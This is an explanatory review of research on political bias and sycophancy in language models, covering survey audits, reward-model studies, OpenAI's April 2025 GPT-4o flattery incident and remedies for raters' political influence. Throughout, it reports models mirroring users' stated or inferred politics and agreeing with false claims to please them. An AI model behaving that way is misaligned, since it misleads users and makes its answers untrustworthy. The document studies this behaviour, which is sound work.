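*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) tested models on questions that another model had written. Santurkar and colleagues cite it as evidence that models express views associated with the political left on issues such as gun rights. According to *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), it also found that models often repeat the user's preferred answer, and that RLHF can make this worse. A survey that asks every question without describing a user can't measure how much a model's answers would change from one user to another.

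### Surveying the reward model instead

A chatbot's survey answers can reflect every stage of its training. A reward model learns directly from people's choices and can't refuse a question, so a bias among raters should be easiest to find there.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) applied the survey method to seven public reward models. It paired each of 493 Pew questions with each possible answer, had the reward models score the pairs, and converted the scores into percentages. With only two answers, the conversion is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. The percentages can therefore be read as the reward model's prediction of what percentage of raters would choose each answer.

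Overall alignment with people depended mostly on the reward model. On questions from the PRISM dataset, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the order of the groups by alignment tended to be similar across the seven reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for levels of education and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens.

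The reward models came closest to the views of people from the American South and people with less formal education, which were not the groups that OpenAI's tuned models had matched best. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 well, and people with strong political views badly. This pattern looks more like that of the 2023 base models than that of text-davinci-003. If raters had pushed all these systems towards the views of educated liberals, the effect should be clearest in the reward models.

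The rankings may be similar because the reward models had things in common besides their raters' views. Three of the seven came from the same project, OpenAssistant. Developers also usually build a reward model on top of a pretrained language model, which has its own opinion profile.

The second explanation is that the reward models may have given the answers similar scores. Survey answers such as "not much" are unlike the long chatbot replies that reward models are trained to score. If a reward model gives all four answers nearly the same score, its percentages will be close to 25% each, like Model A's. It will then match divided groups well and united groups badly, whatever its raters believed. Seven reward models with this weakness would all rank the groups in much the same order.

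Researchers could check both explanations by giving the same survey to the language model each reward model was trained from. Any difference in their answers would show what the preference data had added. Surveys of reward models measure the raters' influence more directly than surveys of chatbots do, but they don't isolate it without this comparison.

### The same questions from a conservative

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) challenged the idea that a survey reveals a model's own position. In April 2026 they tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,540 Pew questions and two other political questionnaires, and collected 30,990 responses.

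All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires when given no information about the asker. The researchers then took the 500 Pew questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans and added one sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

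| Stated asker | Closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A third introduction, from a university researcher who audits AI, changed each model's figure by no more than five percentage points. So the politics in the sentence mattered, not just the presence of an extra sentence.

These ranges can be used to roughly separate fixed lean from mirroring. Each model's average across the progressive and conservative askers must lie between 49.5% and 68%. A model with no fixed lean would average about 50%, so the six models range from roughly balanced to moderately Democratic on this measure. The gap between the two askers is at least 42 points for every model and could be as large as 79, so mirroring affects the answers to these questions more than fixed lean does.

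The models moved much further for the conservative than for the progressive. The average shift was about eight times as large when measured by Wasserstein distance. The difference is smaller when measured by share of questions, with shifts of 28 to 62 points for the conservative and 10 to 17 for the progressive. Much of the difference may be a ceiling effect, because a model that already gives Democratic-leaning answers to three quarters of the questions has little room to move further left.

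Törnberg and Schimmel go further and suggest that even the answers models give to an unidentified asker are partly an attempt to please. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 of the most partisan questions, they also had models first say which answer the asker wanted to hear, then give their own. When the asker was not identified, the models named the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. The figure was 87% when the asker was presented as a progressive and 19% when presented as a conservative.

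This evidence is suggestive, but a model that knows nothing about the asker may attribute to them the answer it would have given anyway. Its lean would then explain its guess about the asker, rather than the reverse.

A follow-up test by Törnberg and Schimmel also limits their claim. They introduced the asker as a student with civics homework, an ordinary American or a retiree with a postal survey. These introductions shifted the answers by at most 0.035 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models lean left mainly to please an imagined academic, the retiree should have received noticeably different answers. The researchers accept that they haven't shown the lean would disappear with a truly neutral prompt.

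They also point out that the models that leaned furthest left at first moved furthest right for the conservative, with a correlation of 0.80, and they take this as a sign of accommodation. A correlation like this would also appear if all six models ended up in about the same place, since those that started further left would have further to move. With only six models, a correlation of that size falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

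The main result, which doesn't depend on this argument, is that one sentence about the asker moved all six models from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. A single survey score is therefore a poor description of how a model responds to its users.

### Wording, labels and opinions

Models respond differently to the various ways users reveal their politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using differently worded versions of the same questions, such as "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the wording alone reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

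The researchers also gave the models a short biography of the user. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to users described as liberal and those described as conservative ranged from 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. The user's race, gender, age and education, which only hint at politics, had little effect.

A user's stated opinion and political label can also affect a model's responses quite differently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models comment on 450 invented news events. Some prompts described the user as a member of a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", and some included a personal argument for one side. AI judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

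Llama 3.3 70B responded more to users' stated opinions than to political labels. Its comments differed by 10.3 points between users who argued for the right and those who argued for the left, but by only 4.6 points between right-wing and left-wing labels. Kimi K2.5 responded more to labels, which moved its comments by 15.8 points, while stated opinions moved them 5.2 points away from the side the user argued for. Across all 13 models, those that responded more to labels tended to respond less to opinions (a correlation of −0.76).

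If raters reward answers that echo the opinion in the prompt, the trained model should follow stated opinions, which could explain Llama's behaviour but not Kimi's. The exact order of the models is uncertain because the AI judges' scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.63) in a check of 100 comments. Still, an audit that used only one kind of cue would have made either Llama or Kimi look fairly resistant to mirroring.

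### Models that answer some users and not others

Surveys usually force a model to choose an answer. In ordinary conversation, the model can decline to answer, and it may do so more often for some users than others. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested this with 7,500 scripted conversations. The simulated user first revealed a view on a topic through small talk, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for an answer. Two AI judges scored the replies and counted a neutral summary of both sides as a refusal.

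The next table shows the average results for abortion, excluding refusals, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Users ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

| System | Answers refused | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average for any group of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
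| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

GPT-5.5 leaned liberal but also shifted towards the user's views, giving liberals strongly liberal answers and strong conservatives a compromise. Grok also shifted towards the user, but from a conservative starting point. Mistral's answers leaned liberal for all users. Grok and Mistral answered only a minority of the questions, so their figures are less reliable than those for GPT-5.5.

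The other two systems rarely took sides. Google's Gemma 4 refused all 900 times. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strong conservatives 35% of the time and other users 3% of the time. An audit that counted refusals as moderate opinions would have missed this difference because both systems would have looked neutral.

Timoneda also had the simulated users ask about pineapple on pizza. All six systems, including Claude and Gemma, agreed with whatever the user preferred. Those two could evidently mirror users, so they had probably been trained or otherwise set up to hold back on topics like abortion. Timoneda treats this restraint as company policy but notes that outsiders usually can't tell whether a rule, a filter or the training itself produced it.

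### When the system already knows the user

Many chatbots now store information about their users and add it to later prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models, using 3,298 messages designed to draw out inappropriate agreement, each attributed to an invented character. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that character just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average.

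The profile's effect on agreement ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different character made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to the presence of a profile. The effect was also weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. With 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of maths, science and coding in between, agreement was only 2.42 points higher than without added context.

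Most of these messages weren't specifically about politics, and the characters' profiles were tidier than real ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used real conversations, in which 38 American students chatted with GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Two models then wrote explanations of political topics with and without access to a student's chats, and the student rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views.

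Access to the chats increased mirroring only when the model could infer the student's politics. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. In those cases, mirroring was about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale than when the model couldn't tell. Models can therefore mirror users who never state their politics, though a few weeks of requests for help with coursework may not reveal enough to infer them.

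These effects arise when people use the model, after raters have finished their work. Raters may have helped train the model to agree with users, but the stored profile determines which opinions it agrees with. Two people can therefore get different political answers from the same model.

### Other sources of the same profile

If a model answers a survey much as educated liberals do, it might have learned this from educated, liberal raters, but at least four other causes could produce the same result.

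One possible explanation is the pretraining text, which the model learned from before any feedback. The base models surveyed in 2023 did not favour liberals over conservatives, which counts against this explanation for models of that time. It can't be ruled out for newer models, whose developers use different text. Pretraining could also have a delayed effect. If the careful, polite text in a model's training data came disproportionately from liberal writers, then training the model to sound careful and polite could bring out their opinions as well. The case for an early origin is stronger for mirroring, because in stage-by-stage tests of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the models already took the user's side about 72% of the time after pretraining alone.

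Another possible source is the written guidelines that raters follow. Like a definition of toxicity, they can carry their author's lean into the data. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they want their models to follow, and both say they want political neutrality. According to Timoneda, neither company's main public statement on political answers covers how the model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Those statements may help explain a fixed lean or a refusal, but they are a less likely source of mirroring.

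Company policy can also affect a model's answers without involving raters. xAI's leadership presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots it considered too progressive, and Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right by 2025. Timoneda also found that Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but not liberals on abortion, whereas Grok 3 had accommodated both. A company could make such changes with new training data, an AI judge or hidden instructions in every prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel queried the models directly and added no hidden instructions, so such instructions can't explain their results, but a policy trained into the models could.

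Finally, the choice of questions can create or hide a lean. On the Political Compass Test, one of the questionnaires used by Törnberg and Schimmel, 36 statements express right-wing views and only 20 express left-wing ones. Anyone who tends to agree with statements will therefore look more right-wing than they are. The models still scored on the left, so this imbalance makes their lean look smaller, but a questionnaire with the opposite imbalance would exaggerate it.

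A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it writes in its own words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that seven models' answers in the two formats fell on the same side of an issue 70.6% of the time. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) had earlier asked models to write statements from the point of view of people with particular opinions, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. The models did this better for the opinion they had chosen in a survey only 51.5% of the time, hardly more than chance. That test measured how well a model argues a position on request, rather than which position it takes unprompted, but the result still suggests that survey answers shouldn't be treated as a summary of everything a model will write about politics.

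Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the contractors described in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. But they warned that the resemblance did not establish who had rated answers for the models they tested, because OpenAI had not published the data or described the workforce behind its commercial products.

### A test that could separate them

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a model saved at successive points in its training, or a base model with its tuned version, which would show when a lean appears. Raters didn't introduce a lean that is already in the base model. If it appears during preference training, it could have come from the raters, their guidelines, or the answers they had to choose from.

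To separate the effect of raters' politics from the effect of the guidelines, researchers would have to vary both. They could recruit liberals and conservatives, give half of each group one set of guidelines and half another, and have everyone compare the same pairs of answers. They would then train four copies of one base model, each on the feedback from one combination of politics and guidelines. A few more copies, trained on random halves of one political group's feedback, would show how much two copies can differ by chance.

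Each copy would take the same political survey with a progressive asker, a conservative asker and no stated asker, in both multiple-choice and free-text form for each. The explanations predict different results.

| Main source of the lean | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Text used in pretraining | The base model and all four copies lean the same way |
| Raters' own views | Copies differ by the raters' politics, even under the same guidelines |
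| Written guidelines | Copies differ by the guidelines, whoever the raters were |
| Accommodation of the asker | Each copy's answers change with the stated asker |
| Format of the questions | The lean changes or disappears in free text |

More than one of these could be true. If so, the design would also show how large each effect was, which a survey of a finished chatbot can't do.

Ali and colleagues tested only one part of this design, the change of raters. Outsiders could run the full test on an open model such as OLMo 3, but not on a closed one such as GPT-5.5, because they don't have its base model or its raters' choices.

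## Feedback in deployed systems, and what developers do about raters' views

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial chatbot with different raters, so most of what they know about the feedback used to train it comes from the company that made it. Companies tend to publish such details about early research models, or after something has gone wrong. OpenAI published some in 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users.

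### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

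OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

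Some invented numbers show how an extra signal can do this. Suppose that in two cases the main signal scores corrections 0.5 points above agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.85 points above corrections. If the thumbs signal has 0.3 times the weight of the main one, corrections score about 0.25 points higher overall. If it has 0.7 times the weight, agreement scores about 0.1 points higher. Under the formula given earlier, with a β of 5, a model that starts out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 23% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second.

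OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The company later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which flattery also raises if people reward it.

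OpenAI presented these causes as an early assessment. Neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed. The episode is still the clearest public case of a widely used chatbot becoming more agreeable after its developer gave users' approval more influence over training.

However, the case provides no evidence about ideology. Users were rating replies to their own messages, as in author-coupled labelling, so liberals and conservatives who rewarded their own side would both have taught the model to agree with the user. The thumbs ratings could have produced a fixed political lean if, for example, one side's supporters rated replies more often, but OpenAI published no figures on users' politics. Its examples of the fault were about emotions and impulsive decisions. The ratings also came from members of the public,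 so better screening of hired raters would not have helped.

### Who the hired raters were

Older research projects provide more detail about hired raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI sent its roughly 40 contractors a voluntary survey, and 19 replied. Of those 19, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The published results also cover gender and ethnicity, but not politics. Because the survey was anonymous, OpenAI could not have linked the answers to anyone's labels.

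Anthropic recruited workers in the United States for its early helpfulness data. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) report in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the raters were largely white.

An American left-right scale may poorly describe the political views of raters like OpenAI's. A Bangladeshi contractor can have firm views on religion or politics at home but no settled opinion on American gun control. Most of the toxicity studies used American raters, so their findings about the effects of raters' attitudes may not apply to raters elsewhere.

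### How screening can narrow the range of views

OpenAI selected InstructGPT's contractors with a test. Applicants marked which texts were sensitive, a category that included political content, and ranked several answers to the same prompts. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own judgments on both tasks, though they did not apply the cutoff rigidly. They also graded applicants' answers to sensitive prompts and asked them which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge.

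A small political difference in test scores can strongly affect which raters get hired. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the applicants share the researchers' politics and match their judgments on 80% of test items, while the other half match on 70%. On a 40-item test with a 75% cutoff, about 84% of the first group and 31% of the second would pass, so 73% of those who passed would share the researchers' politics. The effect would be much smaller if few test items touched on politics.

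OpenAI also hired a second group of raters without the screening test and kept their judgments out of training. The unscreened raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. Screening did not obviously make raters more alike overall. But only 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content, so even large differences on those prompts would hardly change the averages.

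Other developers have screened raters differently. Anthropic's researchers chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and the variety of their conversations. They did not filter by agreement, and later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. According to Lodoen and Orchard, another team relied on a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts. Such a group should produce more accurate labels if the experts are right about the facts, but on questions of value it reproduces the experts' opinions.

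Developers can also select raters who agree with each other. This removes careless workers, but it may also remove the only conservative on an otherwise liberal team. It doesn't correct a bias that the whole team shares. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out this weakness in agreement checks generally.

### Political instructions and recent practice

While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Under the evaluation guidelines, for example, a good answer to a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail rejects the premise. Contractors following the training priorities had more reason to reward an answer that went along with the user.

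The instructions given to raters can affect how a model answers. OpenAI's researchers noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions, and suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

In 2023, OpenAI published part of its guidelines on political topics, in which it told reviewers not to favour any political group. It described any biases that emerged anyway as "bugs, not features". In one example from the guidelines, a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, and the assistant should provide it "without qualifiers". A reviewer who opposes fossil fuels would therefore have to reward an argument they disagree with. OpenAI also held weekly meetings with reviewers to answer questions and clarify the guidelines.

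Boucher (2023) tried that request in *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide*, and ChatGPT began by declining to take a position and ended with a caveat. The model did not follow the guideline that time, though one attempt is weak evidence. Judging by the laboratory experiments, reviewers may not follow such guidelines perfectly either.

By 2025, OpenAI was also testing finished models for political bias. The press report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* says the company found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. It also links the work to pressure from the American government, which had barred "woke" AI from federal contracts that July.

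OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias. That share is hard to interpret because most conversations are not about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the same figure would allow bias in up to 1% of political responses. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 members of the public worldwide on how its models should behave. They largely agreed with its existing rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with.

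Testing answers and consulting people about rules are useful whoever the raters are, but neither shows whose preferences went into the training data. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mentions a wide variety of reward signals but doesn't say how much of the feedback comes from hired raters or how it chooses them.

### Whether a rater's ideology is an error

OpenAI's phrase "bugs, not features" implies that political influence from raters is a mistake. A developer who wants a model to reflect public opinion might instead want raters to express their political views in their ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right approach depends on what raters are for, which developers seldom make clear.

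He distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct. The table applies each role to a toxicity label and a political answer.

| Role | Question about a post | Question about a political answer |
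|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Does it break the company's rule? | Does it follow the company's policy? |
| Evidence about a fact | Would it harm the people it describes? | Are its factual claims correct? |
| Evidence about a community | How many people would find it offensive? | How many people on each side would call it fair? |
| Authority | Should the system remove it? | Should the chatbot take a side at all? |

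If raters are extensions of the designers, any influence of their own ideology on their ratings is an error in both cases. A rater who thinks a racist joke is harmless should still flag it if the company's rule covers it, and the designers can overrule a rater who doesn't. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Treating raters this way makes the company clearly responsible for the results, but it leaves important decisions to a few designers, whose politics may be as one-sided as any rater's.

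When raters supply evidence about a fact, their ideology matters only if it affects their accuracy. If liberal and conservative raters disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, at least one side must be wrong, so asking labour economists makes more sense than balancing the parties. When raters judge whether posts are harmful, people from the targeted group may notice harms that others miss. Coyne therefore recommends a wide range of raters for such questions, even if the mix doesn't match the population.

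When the goal is to find out what a community thinks, raters' political views are part of what should be measured. In the earlier example, 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives would flag a post, so the correct figure for an evenly divided population is 60%. A workforce that is 70% liberal would produce a figure of 68%, and a majority vote would replace the percentage with the single label "toxic". Coyne recommends keeping the percentage. He also warns against using agreement between raters as a measure of quality here, because raters from a divided community should disagree.

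Coyne thinks this role suits offensiveness best, but he favours giving raters authority over political controversies. A randomly chosen, representative group of raters would act as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the company a reason to change the model. His example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the result is a fact, but argues that the decision to refuse needs democratic input.

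A chatbot's political answers can affect people other than the user, which is some reason to give the public a say. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* cites an experiment from early 2024 in which people discussed politics with several language models. People of all political orientations became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although the researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone.

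The election example also shows a danger in giving raters authority. A representative group of raters could vote to keep a chatbot silent about a fact most of them dislike. Someone must also decide which public the raters represent. Raters in one country have no obvious right to decide what a chatbot tells people in another, whether they are contractors in the Philippines rating answers for American voters or Americans rating answers for Filipinos.

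If a company recruits raters to represent the public but dismisses those who disagree with its researchers, the raters lose the independence that made them representative. Coyne warns that such a company could appear to share responsibility for a model's behaviour while keeping control of it. The 1,000 people OpenAI surveyed seem to have provided evidence more than exercised authority, because the company still decided what to change.

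InstructGPT's contractors had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that they could have applied company policy, community standards or their own beliefs. Their disagreements may therefore have come partly from vague instructions that let them use different criteria.

### Comparing the remedies

Developers have several options for limiting the influence of raters' politics or stopping a model from simply agreeing with users. The table gives predictions based on the mechanisms in earlier sections, not measured results.

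| Remedy | Effect on a fixed lean | Effect on mirroring | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record raters' attitudes | Makes the raters' part measurable | Helps to identify the cause | Sensitive personal data |
| Independent labelling | Could increase it | Reduces the part due to self-agreement | Raters may misread the user |
| Balanced panels | Reduces the raters' part | Little | More ratings |
| Separate accuracy from preference | Reduces it on factual questions | Reduces it on factual questions | Experts and checking time |
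| Audit by claim validity | Little | Reduces undeserved agreement | Grading errors |
| Require approval across divides | Reduces the raters' part | Little if raters try to please the user | Many ratings and fewer usable answers |

Developers can record raters' attitudes with a short questionnaire that takes a few minutes. The toxicity studies show that the answers can reveal patterns that demographic data miss. Collecting them does not by itself change the model, and they are useful only if they are linked to each rater's labels, unlike those in InstructGPT's anonymous survey. Raters may reasonably worry about an employer holding a record of their politics, so an outside organisation could keep the answers and give the developer only group results.

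Developers could cheaply adopt independent labelling by having crowdworkers rate answers to each other's prompts. Outside readers' ratings in the study by Rehani and colleagues are encouraging, but the effect on a trained model is untested. Outside raters know less than users about what a user wanted, and showing them real conversations may compromise users' privacy. Developers would also need to balance the raters' political views so that the ratings don't consistently lean one way.

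The simplest balanced panel has one liberal and one conservative judge the same answers. This need not be expensive if developers use it only where opinions matter. About 7.7% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinionated content. With one rater per comparison, adding a second for those prompts alone would raise the number of ratings by about 8%. But someone would have to identify the prompts first, and recruiting a balanced workforce may be harder than paying for the extra ratings. OpenAI wrote that it could not legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria.

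The evidence for balancing raters is limited. Sana and colleagues found only a small benefit from reweighting raters to match the population, and their quotas didn't include politics. Balance also doesn't guarantee a neutral model. If liberal and conservative preferences cancel out exactly, the reward gap is zero and training leaves the model's existing lean in place, so a model that gave liberal answers 70% of the time would still do so.

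Coyne describes an alternative called jury learning, in which a model learns to predict each rater's labels. The developer then chooses which kinds of raters should decide a case, and in what proportions. The choice is at least explicit, and the developer can change it without collecting new labels. But predicting a rater's labels requires enough data on that rater, and the toxicity studies suggest that group membership alone is a poor substitute for that data.

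A developer could separate accuracy from preference by having experts check an answer's facts and asking other raters which answer they prefer. Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities and cites experiments in which rating qualities individually worked better than giving a single overall rating. But separate questions alone would not remove bias, as Edwards and Smith's experiments on judging logic showed.

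Experts cost more than crowdworkers, and many political questions have no purely factual answer. The developer must also decide how much each score counts. The GPT-4o update illustrates how a company can include a signal that discourages sycophancy and still give it too little weight.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether raters rewarded agreement with true or false claims, then adjusting the balance between the two before training. They point out that even when most claims in a dataset are true and raters have good reason to reward agreement, training on those ratings can still teach a model to agree with claims that aren't true.

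Suppose a dataset has 900 comparisons involving valid claims, where the agreeing response wins 60% of the time, and 100 involving invalid claims, where it wins 40%. The agreeing response then wins 58% of the time overall. If the developer gives both kinds equal total weight, the figure falls to 50%, so a reward model can no longer do better by favouring agreement in general. But each comparison with an invalid claim, including any that is mislabelled, then counts nine times as much as one with a valid claim.

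An AI grader makes such an audit affordable. The Meta team's grader matched expert judgments on 92.9% of 99 items set aside for testing. The team proposed rebalancing the data but did not train a model on rebalanced data, so the benefit is unproven. Validity labels are least useful for politics, where many claims are contested. For contested claims, a developer could instead check whether raters reward agreement with left-wing and right-wing users equally.

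**Requiring approval across divides.** X, formerly Twitter, uses this approach in Community Notes, which lets users propose corrections to posts. Other contributors rate whether a note is helpful, and X shows it publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it well. The basic version of its published algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

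The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, so it does not need a political questionnaire. When one side likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term accounts for most of the pattern and the quality score stays low. A note that both sides like gets a high quality score.

The same method could help with chatbot answers when the raters are politically unbalanced. Suppose 70% of raters are liberal and 30% are conservative. Answer A is approved by 90% of liberals and 10% of conservatives, while answer B is approved by 60% of each group. A wins on a simple average, by 66% to 60%, but B wins under a rule that requires approval from both sides.

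The algorithm needs many people to rate the same answers, and each person to rate many answers. InstructGPT's data would not have been suitable because most comparisons had only one rater. The shared prompts in Meta's Community Alignment would be a better starting point. Many proposed notes on X never win enough support to appear, and a training set built this way would probably lose answers on the most divisive subjects, where raters' politics matter most. The method might also reward vague answers that offend nobody.

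Community Notes contributors rate corrections to public posts, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbots. One difference is that a chatbot's answer is addressed to a particular user and can be written to please them. If liberal and conservative raters both choose an answer because it agrees with the user, the algorithm would treat their shared choice as a sign of quality.
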